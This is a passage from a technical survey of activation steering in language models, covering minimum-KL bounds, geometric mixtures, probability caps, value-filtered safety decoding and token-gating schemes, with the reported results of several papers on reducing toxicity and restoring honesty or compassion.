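(average of s under q) − λ · KL(q‖p)

where λ sets how much each nat of divergence counts against the score. The solution is the unsteered distribution reweighted by an exponential of the score:

q*(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/λ) / Z

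where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short:

1. Taking logarithms of the solution gives s(x) = λ ln(q*(x)/p(x)) + λ ln Z.
2. Substituting this into the objective turns it into λ ln Z − λ · KL(q‖q*).
3. The first term does not depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best choice is q = q*.

The same argument works for whole texts. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the whole-text version as their ideal in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, and note that adding vectors to activations generally cannot reach it exactly.

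If λ = 1/α and the token score M replaces s, the solution is the steering formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. In their simplified model, a plain steering vector therefore already gives the highest average score possible for the divergence it causes, and maximizing the same score with a KL penalty would only lower α. The text loses fluency because M is highest for tokens such as "joy", and the penalty does not change M.

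Changing the score helps more. In the concert example, a steering vector gives "great", "superb" and "sublime" scores of 1, 2 and 3. If all three words had the same score, the optimum would multiply their probabilities by the same factor and keep their natural proportions. The second and third rows below have the same total probability for enthusiastic words.

| | great | superb | sublime | All three | KL(q‖p), nats | Perplexity under p |
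|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10% | 4% | 1% | 15% | 0 | 2.9 |
| Steering vector, α = 2 | 9% | 28% | 52% | 89% | 2.35 | 36 |
| Equal scores | 59% | 24% | 6% | 89% | 1.36 | 12 |

### The least divergence a behaviour needs

The 1.36 nats in the last row are the minimum for any method that raises the enthusiastic share from 15% to 89%. More generally, let P be the probability of some event under the unsteered model and Q its probability under the steered one. Grouping the outcomes by whether the event occurs splits the divergence exactly:

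KL(q‖p) = Q ln(Q/P) + (1 − Q) ln((1 − Q)/(1 − P)) + Q · D₁ + (1 − Q) · D₀

D₁ is the divergence between q and p among outcomes where the event occurs, and D₀ is the divergence among outcomes where it doesn't. Neither can be negative, so the first two terms together are the least possible divergence. A method reaches that minimum only if it leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. In the concert example, the steering vector's divergence is 0.99 nats above the minimum, all because it raises the probability of "sublime" relative to "great".

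Raising an event from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes at least

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.0001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 3.9 nats

for the whole text. The divergence of a text is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so over 100 tokens this is an average of 0.04 nats per token, far below the 0.84 nats that the weather example uses in one step at α = 2.

An efficient method would distribute the 3.9 nats unevenly across tokens. Suppose the unsteered model opens 0.1% of its answers with "Sure", and the behaviour occurs in a tenth of those answers and in no others. To raise the behaviour's probability to 0.5 with as few nats as possible, a decoder must raise "Sure" to 50% and then make the behaviour almost certain in the answers that follow. The first token accounts for 2.8 of the 3.9 nats. If a rule allowed only 0.04 nats at every step, "Sure" could rise to only about 2%.

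To choose well at each step, the decoder also needs to know how likely each continuation is to end in the behaviour. A fixed steering vector doesn't use this information and is applied at every position, even where the behaviour is no longer in doubt. Real steering can therefore be expected to move predictions further from the unsteered model's than the minimum. According to the formula, the excess distance comes from changes in which texts appear among those that show the behaviour, or among those that don't. If the excess is large and falls in the first group, the steered model shows the behaviour in a form that the unsteered model would hardly ever use. Some excess can be intentional, for instance when the goal is a stronger display of a trait but the event is defined only by whether the trait is present.

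### What steering uses in practice

Entesari and colleagues measured the divergence of several methods directly. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector at each position of the answer, just before the unembedding matrix. For each prompt, it samples a batch of answers, scores them with a reward model, adjusts the vectors to raise the scores under a penalty that limits them, and repeats.

The comparison of penalties used 100 prompts, the 1.2-billion-parameter model LFM2.5, and answers of up to 512 tokens. AISP is an earlier method that tries random perturbations of the same activations and gives more weight to those with high rewards. The reward is that of the best answer found during the search.

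| Method | Reward | Total length of the vectors | Divergence, nats per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on KL itself | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | none | at most 5.5 |

The bottom-right figure was calculated rather than measured. Picking the best of 256 samples cannot make any text more than 256 times as likely, so the divergence cannot exceed ln 256.

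MISVO's reward was 0.71 higher than simple selection's, but its divergence was at least 42 nats higher. A divergence of 47.5 nats is enough to raise an event's probability from one in 10²⁰ to certainty, so most of MISVO's divergence probably came from changes that the reward did not require. The comparison is rough because Entesari and colleagues measured the divergence of the final vectors on texts from the unsteered model, while the best answer may come from an earlier round, and because rewards varied widely among prompts.

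The penalty on KL itself did worse than MISVO on both measures. A KL term in the objective thus does not ensure a small KL in the result. Its gradient depends on how each token changes all later predictions, and estimates of that effect from a few samples are noisy. MISVO avoids the problem by using an approximation that it can calculate exactly:

½ · (variance, under p, of the changes that steering makes to the logits)

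This quantity also gives the quadratic rise in cross-entropy for small α. Raising every logit equally adds nothing to it, since the probabilities don't change. The approximation fails for strong steering. In the weather example, it gives 0.37 nats at α = 2 and 1.5 at α = 4, but the true values are 0.84 and 3.5. The shortfall is greatest for rare tokens that steering promotes, because their small probability under p gives them little weight in the variance.

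In a larger test with 500 prompts and four models, MISVO's reward was 0.44 to 1.02 higher than best-of-N selection's, and the two scored similarly on repetition and relevance to the prompt. AISP did better on one model, Llama 3 8B. The same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so part of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, set the divergence budget first and calculated the coefficient from it. They steered reasoning models towards shorter working, using a vector from 50 pairs of long and short solutions. Their budget was KL(p‖q) ≤ 0.001 nats at each step. If the logits respond linearly to steering, the largest safe coefficient is

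α = 2 · √0.001 / a

where a is the length of the change in the logits for α = 1. A second factor lowers α when the response is curved. The formula is cautious. In the weather model a is 2.29, so α would be 0.028, and the divergence would be about a fourteenth of the budget. On real models the researchers used the median value of a over 50 calibration states, so the limit is not a guarantee for every token.

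On the MATH500 benchmark, steering a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced its average token use from 3,984 to 1,543, and accuracy went from 88.8% to 89.0%. Across three models and two benchmarks, length fell by 34% to 67% and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. When the researchers varied the coefficient α for the Qwen model, accuracy began to drop close to the value given by the formula. This is encouraging evidence for choosing α by a divergence budget, although it comes from one model and one benchmark.

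Azizi and colleagues limited KL(p‖q), the direction less sensitive to improbable text. Raising an event's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes 3.9 nats of KL(q‖p) but can take as little as 0.69 nats of KL(p‖q), because KL(p‖q) averages over texts from the unsteered model, where the event almost never occurs. A limit of 0.001 nats per token would allow 1 nat over a thousand tokens, which is enough for that increase under KL(p‖q).

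### Geometric mixtures

A decoder can also pull the steered prediction back towards the unsteered one by mixing the two:

q′(x) = q(x)^w · p(x)^(1−w) / B

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 and B makes the probabilities add up to one. This is a geometric mixture, and averaging the two models' logits with weights w and 1 − w gives the same result. Among all distributions, it has the smallest value of

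w · KL(q′‖q) + (1 − w) · KL(q′‖p)

because this sum equals the divergence of q′ from the mixture plus a constant. *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) uses a related result to combine two language models. It looks for the prediction that minimises the larger of two divergences, after an adjustment for the text so far, and the optimality condition again leads to a geometric mixture.

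When steering follows the formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the mixture is the same as steering at a coefficient of wα. Mixing the weather predictions for α = 4 with the unsteered ones at w = 0.5 gives exactly the predictions for α = 2. A mixture can therefore differ from ordinary steering only where the logits respond nonlinearly to α. For instance, when a vector is added at a middle layer with a very high α, q no longer depends on the prompt, but the mixture still does because it contains p.

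That protection is small when w is close to 1. At w = 0.9, p contributes as if its temperature were 10. A token with a probability of one in a million under p and 50% under q still keeps about a quarter of its probability under q, before the division by B.

The mixture became part of steering through Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*. Their method, PPLM, steers GPT-2 without a fixed vector. Before each new token, it does the following:

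1. Score the predicted text for the target attribute, using either a list of topic words or a small classifier.
2. Change the stored activations of earlier tokens in the direction that raises this score, while a KL term with a weight of 0.01 favours predictions close to the unsteered ones. Repeat this 3 to 10 times.
3. Mix the new prediction with the unsteered one, with w between 0.8 and 0.95, and sample a token.

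The researchers also generated several texts, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the remaining text with the best attribute score. People rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
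| Steered, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, steering had a large effect and reduced fluency only slightly. For sentiment, it did no better than choosing among unsteered texts, and fluency fell by 0.75 points even with both safeguards. Perplexity did not reflect this loss, at 41.8 for the steered sentiment texts and 42.1 for the unsteered ones. Selection restored much of the fluency, probably because it removed repetitive texts. All four variants used the same strict top-k sampling with k = 10, which also helps fluency. The comparison varies the steering and the selection, so it does not measure how much the KL term or the mixture contributed.

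### Capping how much likelier a token can become

A KL limit applies to an average, so one token can still become thousands of times as likely if its share stays modest. A ratio cap rules this out. It requires

q′(x) ≤ c · p(x)

for every token x, where c is at least 1. If the unsteered model gives a harmful word a probability of 0.001 and c is 2, the word cannot exceed 0.002. The decoder cuts each steered probability down to c · p(x) and gives the surplus to tokens that are still below their caps. The result closest to q has the form

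q′(x) = min(κ · q(x), c · p(x))

where the decoder raises κ until the probabilities add up to one.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that takes min(q(x), c · p(x)) and rescales all the probabilities. Rescaling pushes the probabilities of some outcomes back above c · p(x). The table shows both versions applied to the concert example with α = 2 and c = 3.

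| Decoder | great | superb | sublime | All three | KL, nats | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9% | 28% | 52% | 89% | 2.35 | 52-fold |
| Cut and rescale | 27% | 34% | 8% | 69% | 0.86 | 8.5-fold |
| Strict cap | 30% | 12% | 3% | 45% | 0.25 | 3-fold |

The strict cap limits the enthusiastic share to three times its unsteered value, however large α is. The words keep their natural proportions, so the divergence is the smallest possible for a share of 45%. A relative floor of β = 0.1 gave a similar share, 47%, but left "great" as the only enthusiastic word.

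Unlike a floor, the strict cap also limits the probability of whole texts. Each token is at most c times as likely as under the unsteered model, so a text of T tokens is at most c^T times as likely, and so is any event, since an event is a set of texts. With c = 1.05 and 100 tokens, c^T is about 131, so an event with an unsteered probability of 0.0001 stays below about 0.013. The corresponding KL limit of 4.9 nats would, on its own, allow the event's probability to reach 0.5. The cap is stricter because it limits every text separately. Under the cap, the event's probability can reach 0.5 only if c is at least 1.09.

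A cap this low leaves little steering effect at any one step. At c = 1.05, the enthusiastic share in the concert example cannot rise above 15.75%. A cap of 2 allows visible changes, but over 100 steps it compounds to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is too large to be a useful limit. One remedy is to vary the cap from step to step and limit the product of the caps over the whole text. The decoder returns to the unsteered model when another steered step would push the product past the limit. A limit of 131 would allow four steps at c = 3, with the rest unsteered. The method would then need a way to choose which four steps to steer.

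Unlike a floor, a cap also slows repetition loops at the start. In the weather example, with the same copying bonus as before and α = 2, the unsteered model has a 0.6% chance of writing "glorious" three times in a row.

| Decoder at α = 2 | Chance of three in a row |
|---|---|
| No limit | 29% |
| Floor, β = 0.1 | 33% |
| Strict cap, c = 3 | 11% |

After two uses, the unsteered probability of "glorious" rises to 38%, so a cap of c = 3 no longer restricts the word. A cap close to 1 would keep loops nearly as rare as they are without steering.

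Prinster and colleagues choose the cap c from data instead of by trial and error. They start with a model whose rate of rule violations is acceptable and a second model optimised for some goal. They label the first model's outputs for violations, then estimate the second model's violation rate under any cap by reweighting each output by the ratio of its probabilities. The procedure tests caps from the strictest upwards and stops before the estimated rate, with a safety margin, exceeds the user's limit. Its guarantee holds on average and depends on the chosen cap changing little when one labelled example changes.

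An experiment tested this on a small language model that proposes sequences in a synthetic version of molecule design. Without a cap, over 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the design rules. With a cap, the violation rate followed the chosen value, and moderate caps gave slightly better designs than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The experiment used further training rather than activation steering, and it capped the probability of whole sequences, which avoids the growth of c^T.

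A whole-text cap would be difficult to apply to strong steering. The usual method is to generate a complete steered text and accept it with probability min(1, c · p/q). MISVO's final divergence was 47.5 nats. If a typical steered text were that much more likely under q than under p, and c were 131, the decoder would accept about one text in 10¹⁸.

### Filtering the unsteered model by predicted safety

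Another approach reverses the roles. The decoder samples from the unsteered model and uses a score for the desired behaviour only to reject tokens. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, developed this to make answers safer. Their score is the value V, the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the unsteered model continues from the text so far. At each step:

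1. Draw a batch of candidate tokens from p.
2. Estimate V for the text with each candidate added.
3. Accept the first candidate whose value is at or above a threshold τ.
4. If none passes, take the candidate with the highest value.

Apart from the fallback in step 4, this method samples from p with the low-value tokens removed and the rest rescaled. No distribution that excludes those tokens has a smaller KL(q‖p). When every token passes, the method samples from p unchanged, as the unsteered model would. A KL-penalised method instead reweights the tokens at every step where their scores differ.

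The filter can still interrupt an answer that would have turned out safe, if V dips below τ on the way. Einbinder and colleagues proved a limit on how often this happens. Averaged over prompts, it comes to

share of safe answers disrupted ≤ τ/(1 − τ) · (unsafe answers / safe answers)

where the second ratio describes the unsteered model. The reason is that, among answers that end up safe, the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, show no tendency to rise or fall from one token to the next. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a one in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If 84% of unsteered answers are safe, a threshold of 0.5 disrupts at most 19% of them and a threshold of 0.2 at most 5%.

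The proof requires the true V, but in practice a small neural network estimates V from the model's activations. The researchers therefore set τ using a separate collection of safe answers, so that the filter would disrupt no more than a chosen share of them. The measured share stayed close to that target.

The experiments compared the filter with other methods that use the same estimate of V, on three models of moderate size and three safety datasets, with an LLM as judge. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers were the most similar to the unsteered model's, and they were about as helpful as those of the other methods. One of these methods was controlled decoding, which samples from p(x) · exp(λV), the form of the KL-penalised solution (a larger λ here means stronger steering). The table gives the share of harmless answers, including results from a test that added random noise to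 V at twice its normal variation.

| Dataset | Unsteered | Filter | Controlled decoding | Filter, noisy V | Controlled decoding, noisy V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The standard errors are about two points, so only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF is clear from a single comparison. However, the filter was ahead in 14 of 15 settings. In theory, an error in V affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, whereas in controlled decoding it changes every probability. The filter loses this advantage when many tokens have values close to τ.

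To get these results, the researchers set the filter to disrupt up to 45% of safe answers on HH-RLHF, 65% on BeaverTails and 85% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The same Llama model labelled the data for training V and judged the final answers.

The minimum-KL formula may help explain why a filter can improve safety and still stay close to the unsteered model. Raising the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5% requires a KL divergence of only 0.04 nats over a whole answer, about a hundredth of the minimum for raising an event's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5. A filter is much less suited to producing rare behaviour. If V measured the chance of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers, nearly every opening token would fall below any useful threshold. The decoder would rarely draw an acceptable candidate, and most of the text would come from the fallback.

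## Steering only some tokens, or each token by a different amount

Limits on the predictions act after steering has disturbed the activations. Researchers can also disturb the activations less, by leaving some tokens unsteered or by varying the steering strength from token to token. The usual method adds the same αv at every position, which is often unnecessary. If an experimenter steers a model towards Italian, the model will probably continue in Italian by itself after a sentence or two. Further steering adds little Italian but keeps moving the activations away from their normal values. Steering is just as unnecessary where the next token doesn't affect the behaviour, such as in the second half of a word.

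Skipping tokens helps only if some tokens need steering more than others. That would not be true if every step of a text were like the weather example.

| Steering | Cheerful words | "joy" | KL(q‖p) per step, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 at every step | 54% | 6.4% | 0.84 |
| α = 2 at a random half of the steps | 31% | 3.3% | 0.42 |
| α = 1.26 at every step | 31% | 1.9% | 0.27 |

The last two rows have the same share of cheerful words, but the weaker constant steering produces less "joy" and less divergence. When α is small, halving it cuts the divergence to about a quarter, while steering half as many tokens loses the same amount of effect but only halves the divergence. A fair test of any rule for skipping tokens would therefore compare it with constant steering at a lower coefficient, which the rule can beat only if it selects the tokens where steering matters most.

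### Steering tokens at random

The simplest rule is to flip a coin. *A Coin Flip Per Token* steers each token with a fixed probability, written r here because p already stands for the unsteered model:

h′ = h + m · α · v, where m is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise

The rule that sets m is called a gate. A second version decides at random, once per text, whether to steer, and if so, it steers only the first 32 or 64 tokens.

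The steering vector comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few features. The researchers took the ten features that differed most between texts with and without the behaviour, added their directions and scaled the sum to unit length. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity after toxic prompts, and towards fear or sadness after neutral ones. Classifiers scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

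On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering all of them. For fear and sadness, keeping over 75% of the effect required steering 70% of the tokens. Results on Gemma also differed between the two kinds of task.

| Gate on Gemma 2 2B | Tokens actually steered | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token, r = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
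| Each token, r = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Each token, r = 0.9 | 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, r = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, r = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Lowering the share of steered tokens, r, from 0.9 to 0.5 kept 90% of the effect on toxicity but only 43% of the effect on fear. On Gemma's toxicity task, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with r, so the lower rate made the text more fluent with little loss of steering effect.

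The opening-block results suggest why. Steering the first 32 tokens reduced toxicity almost as much as steering nearly all of them, and extending the block to 64 reduced it no further. A continuation that starts politely probably stays polite without further steering. Fear kept increasing with the length of the block, so the model seems to return to neutral text when the steering stops. The coin flip also puts the block version at a disadvantage, because it leaves a tenth of the texts completely unsteered at r = 0.9 and half at r = 0.5.

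These results do not show that random gating is better than steering every token with a lower α. The researchers set α for full steering just below the point where perplexity rose sharply. The effect was already levelling off there, so a lower α might have kept most of it too. The researchers also found that the best α rises as r falls, which cancels some of the fluency gained by skipping tokens.

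Sparse steering can still produce broken sentences. One half-steered text about COVID scored 0.98 for fear, the same as the fully steered version, but contained the words "something I going to tell me going to be okay".

### Three guards on the steered text

The experiments also used three guards against incoherent output. The first restores the activation's original length after steering:

h′ ← h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖

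In the weather example, steering at α = 2 turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), and rescaling turns that into (0.45, 0.89). The length is back to 1, but the activation still points mostly along the steering vector. At a very high α, the result is nearly v scaled to the original length, with almost nothing left of the original activation. Rescaling therefore does not make extreme coefficients safe, though it does keep αv from becoming so long that it outweighs what the later layers add.

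The second guard, clamping, limits the activation's projection onto the steering vector, which measures how far the activation points in that direction:

s = h′ · v

h′ ← h′ + ( clamp(s, γmin, γmax) − s ) · v

The clamp function replaces any value below γmin or above γmax with the nearest limit. The researchers set these limits to 0 and 40. If we ignore rescaling, a push of 30 would take a token with a projection of 25 to 55, and clamping brings it back to 40. The token moves by 15 instead of 30, so tokens that already express the behaviour get a weaker push. When the aim is to suppress a behaviour, the lower limit of 0 lets steering remove the component along v but not reverse it.

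The third guard is a repetition penalty of 1.1. In its usual form, this divides the positive logits of tokens already in the text by 1.1 and multiplies their negative logits by 1.1. A repeated token with a logit of 3.0 drops to 2.73, which lowers its odds by about a quarter at temperature 1. The experiments sampled at temperature 0.1, where the same drop lowers the odds about 15-fold, so the penalty would do much less to stop a loop at ordinary temperatures.

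With all three guards on, perplexity on part of Gemma's toxicity task fell from about 82 to 30, and repetition fell to about a third. *A Coin Flip Per Token* gives no toxicity scores for the two runs. It argues that because both runs added the same vector, the guards did not weaken steering. But clamping and rescaling change the activation after the vector is added, so they can also weaken its effect. The paper does not test the guards separately, and the repetition penalty alone may explain much of the drop in repetition.

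### Fading the push over time

An opening push and a constant one are the two ends of a range of possible schedules. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared them with a push that fades in a straight line over M tokens:

αᵢ = αmax · ( 1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1) )

They steered Mistral 7B Instruct towards other languages, safe or unsafe answers, and formal or informal writing. They computed a separate vector for every step of the answer, each from 30 pairs of prompts containing examples of opposite behaviour.

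Steering only the first token almost never changed the output language. When asked in English to name two desert biomes, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", then continued in English with "to the arid climate". One token is far shorter than a block of 32, but the example shows that an ambiguous opening may not be enough to keep a model on the target behaviour.

The researchers measured fluency as the increase in perplexity over a model prompted with examples of the desired behaviour.

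| Schedule, desert question | Answer | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| First token only, α = 1 | Fluent English | 26.75 |
| Constant, α = 1 | Fluent Italian | 2.57 |
| Fading from α = 1 | Fluent Italian | 2.33 |
| Constant, α = 4 | Italian words without meaning | 5.09 |

The measure gives fluent English a far worse score than meaningless Italian, so it partly measures success at changing the language. Of the two answers in good Italian, the one produced with the fading push scored slightly better. Across all the tests, the fading push kept steering effective with lower perplexity than a constant push at the same α. For safety and formality, though, perplexity at high coefficients was still well above that of the prompted model, and no single schedule suited every behaviour.

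Scalena and colleagues' Dynamic Activation Composition steers each token more strongly the more the steering vector would shift the next-token probabilities, whereas a schedule depends only on the token's position in the answer. If the vector steers toward Italian and the answer is already in Italian, the vector changes the probabilities little, so the method lowers the strength. The researchers reported a strong steering effect and fluent output when they steered several properties at once, such as Italian and safety.

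This kind of signal also falls when the text starts to loop, because the steered and unsteered models then predict the same repeated word. The method would almost stop steering, but the text would keep looping.

### Scaling the push with a classifier

A classifier can detect the unwanted behaviour directly from the activations. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained one for each steered layer, using just 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. To limit overfitting, they reduced the activations to five dimensions before training. The classifier's probability g(h) that an activation belongs to toxic text then scales the push:

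h′ = h + g(h) · α · v

The method steers a token with a probability of 0.9 nine times as strongly as one with 0.1. It takes a weighted average of the original activation and the output of any steering method, so it also works with methods that do more than add a vector. If a layer carries no useful signal, the classifier's output stays near 0.5 and the method steers every token at that layer at roughly half strength.

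As a control that the random-gating study lacked, the researchers varied the overall coefficient both with and without the classifier and compared the best settings. The best setting for each method was the one with the least toxicity among those that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by no more than 3%. The table shows the results for contrastive activation addition.

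| Model | Steering | Toxicity, % | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | None | 25.50 | 13.65 | 60.83 |
| | Constant | 13.67 | 14.27 | 60.02 |
| | Scaled by classifier | 8.64 | 14.16 | 59.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.53 | 14.81 | 53.08 |
| | Constant | 4.51 | 15.52 | 51.79 |
| | Scaled by classifier | 3.48 | 14.78 | 51.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 29.39 | 10.66 | 74.19 |
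| | Constant | 14.19 | 11.12 | 73.05 |
| | Scaled by classifier | 9.79 | 11.02 | 73.02 |

Toxicity was lower with the classifier in all three models, at slightly lower perplexity and nearly the same accuracy. Adding the classifier to two other steering methods, inference-time intervention and LinEAS (which trains the changes at all layers together), also reduced toxicity. Perplexity rose a little in five of the six comparisons with these two methods but stayed within the limit.

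The researchers measured perplexity by running the steered model over Wikipedia sentences, where the classifier should mostly leave the activations unchanged. The toxicity scores came from answers to toxic prompts. The perplexity results are therefore good evidence that the classifier avoids steering text that doesn't need it, but they provide little evidence about the fluency of text that does need steering.

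In a test with a harmless target, the researchers steered Qwen 2.5 away from bananas. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model wrote about programming under constant steering but continued the story when the classifier was used. Given "A monkey loves eating", contrastive activation addition with the classifier avoided bananas but still produced nonsense, in which the monkey ate numbers and lived in a text file.

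### Moving activations to a target or a mirror image

A classifier can also supply a boundary. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a token whose projection onto the unit steering vector lies on the desired side of the boundary gets no push. Write ρ for a token's projection and m for the boundary. For tokens with ρ below m, the two methods are

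target projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ) · v

mirror projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ) · v

Here s is a fixed target, equal to the average projection of well-behaved texts plus α times the standard deviation of those projections. The mirror method reflects the activation to the other side of the boundary when α = 1 and pushes it further when α is higher.

The two rules treat borderline tokens very differently. Suppose m is 0 and well-behaved texts have an average projection of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers chose α = 36 for the target method and α = 4 for the mirror method when steering Llama for honesty.

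| Projection before steering | Push, target method | Push, mirror method |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 23 | 24 |
| −0.1 | 20.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Both methods move a clearly misaligned token by about the same distance. The target method moves a borderline token almost as far, but the mirror method barely moves it.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B system prompts to hide their mistakes or to be dismissive towards people in distress, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, they chose the layer and coefficient that gave the best trait score with acceptable coherence. These are the results for Llama, with MMLU accuracy at the same coefficients.

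| Steering | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU, % | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 94 | 82.2 | 25 | 88 | 82.2 |
| Constant | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Target projection | 77 | 87 | 65.8 | 75 | 91 | 78.3 |
| Mirror projection | 62 | 89 | 78.9 | 71 | 95 | 82.1 |

For compassion, the mirror method scored eight points higher than constant steering on coherence and seven points lower on the trait. For honesty, it scored 13 points lower on the trait and no higher on coherence. On Qwen, constant steering was clearly best for honesty, scoring 80 against 66 for target projection and 54 for mirror projection, with almost equal coherence. The selective methods did better on compassion, scoring 77 and 78 against 71, and all three methods had a coherence of 95. So selective steering has no consistent advantage in single answers when each method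 has a well-chosen coefficient.

Mirror projection has a clearer advantage on tasks unrelated to the trait, where it kept MMLU accuracy within about three points of the original. Target projection lost 16 points under honesty steering because many neutral tokens fell below the boundary and received the full push. Constant steering was also more sensitive to its settings, and coherence collapsed at higher coefficients.

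The methods also differed in longer conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering on Llama, the share of repeated four-token sequences within each answer rose from about 4% to 18% with constant steering but stayed stable with mirror projection. All three methods kept the model compassionate throughout, but coherence declined only with constant steering. Because each answer becomes context for the next, a disturbance that barely matters in one answer can add up over a conversation.

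In the same experiments, steering only the answer's tokens, and not the prompt's, removed most of the steering effect. With constant steering on Llama, the honesty score fell from 75 to 38, while coherence rose by just two points. Steering the prompt probably weakens the harmful instruction before the model starts to answer.

### Choosing tokens within a fixed budget

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of which tokens are steered by comparing gates that steer the same share of tokens with the same vector and coefficient. All the gates use the three guards from *A Coin Flip Per Token*. The first gate steers the tokens least aligned with the target behaviour, which are those whose projection is below a threshold. The researchers adjusted this threshold on separate texts until the gate steered the intended share of tokens.

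The second gate adds a memory, so that it responds to sustained drift more than to one badly aligned token. At each token t:

1. Standardise the projection and subtract it from a desired level. The result is the error e, positive when the text is behind the target.
2. Update a running average of the errors, ē = 0.8 · (previous ē) + 0.2 · e, which covers roughly the last five tokens.
3. Steer with probability b + e + 0.2 · ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constant b sets the overall share of steered tokens.

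The memory is a small correction, so this gate, like the first one, relies mainly on the current token. The second and third terms add up to 1.2e if the error stays the same for many tokens, and to about 1.02e in size if it alternates between positive and negative.

A feedback rule could overcorrect and swing back and forth. Eshraghi and colleagues proved that this one settles in a simplified model where alignment responds linearly to steering. In practice, the main condition is that steering one token shifts the next token's alignment by no more than the amount that normally carries over between tokens. The proof does not cover the full behaviour of a language model.

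One experiment on Gemma 2 2B measured behaviour and fluency on the same task, using four gates to steer half the tokens away from toxicity. Without steering, perplexity was 8.4.

| Signal for the gate | Fall in toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Running average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current token only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both | 0.24 | 8.6 |

The informed gates reduced toxicity more and damaged the text less, so this gain in fluency did not come from weaker steering. Most of the gain came from using the current token. Adding the memory improved the toxicity result by 0.03, and each figure had a standard deviation of 0.02.

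The fluency figures for fear come from a different task, in which the researchers applied the fear vector to Gemma while it answered 200 general requests from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and the share of repeated three-token sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. The table includes two gates based on entropy: one steers where the model is uncertain about the next token, and the other steers where its uncertainty has just risen.

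| Gate | Perplexity, 20% steered | Repetition, 20% steered | Perplexity, 50% steered | Repetition, 50% steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 0.03 | 33.1 | 0.05 |
| High entropy | 26.8 | 0.03 | 31.9 | 0.05 |
| Rise in entropy | 27.2 | 0.03 | 33.5 | 0.06 |
| Least aligned tokens | 24.3 | 0.02 | 27.1 | 0.03 |
| Feedback with memory | 23.6 | 0.01 | 25.4 | 0.02 |

Randomly steering a fifth of the tokens avoids more than four-fifths of the rise in perplexity, but loses most of the fear that steering produces. *A Coin Flip Per Token* used the same model and coefficient, and found that even r = 0.3 produced only 22% of the fear that r = 0.9 did. At small budgets, the entropy gates affected behaviour about as much as random gating did, so their low perplexity when steering 20% of tokens mostly reflects weak steering.

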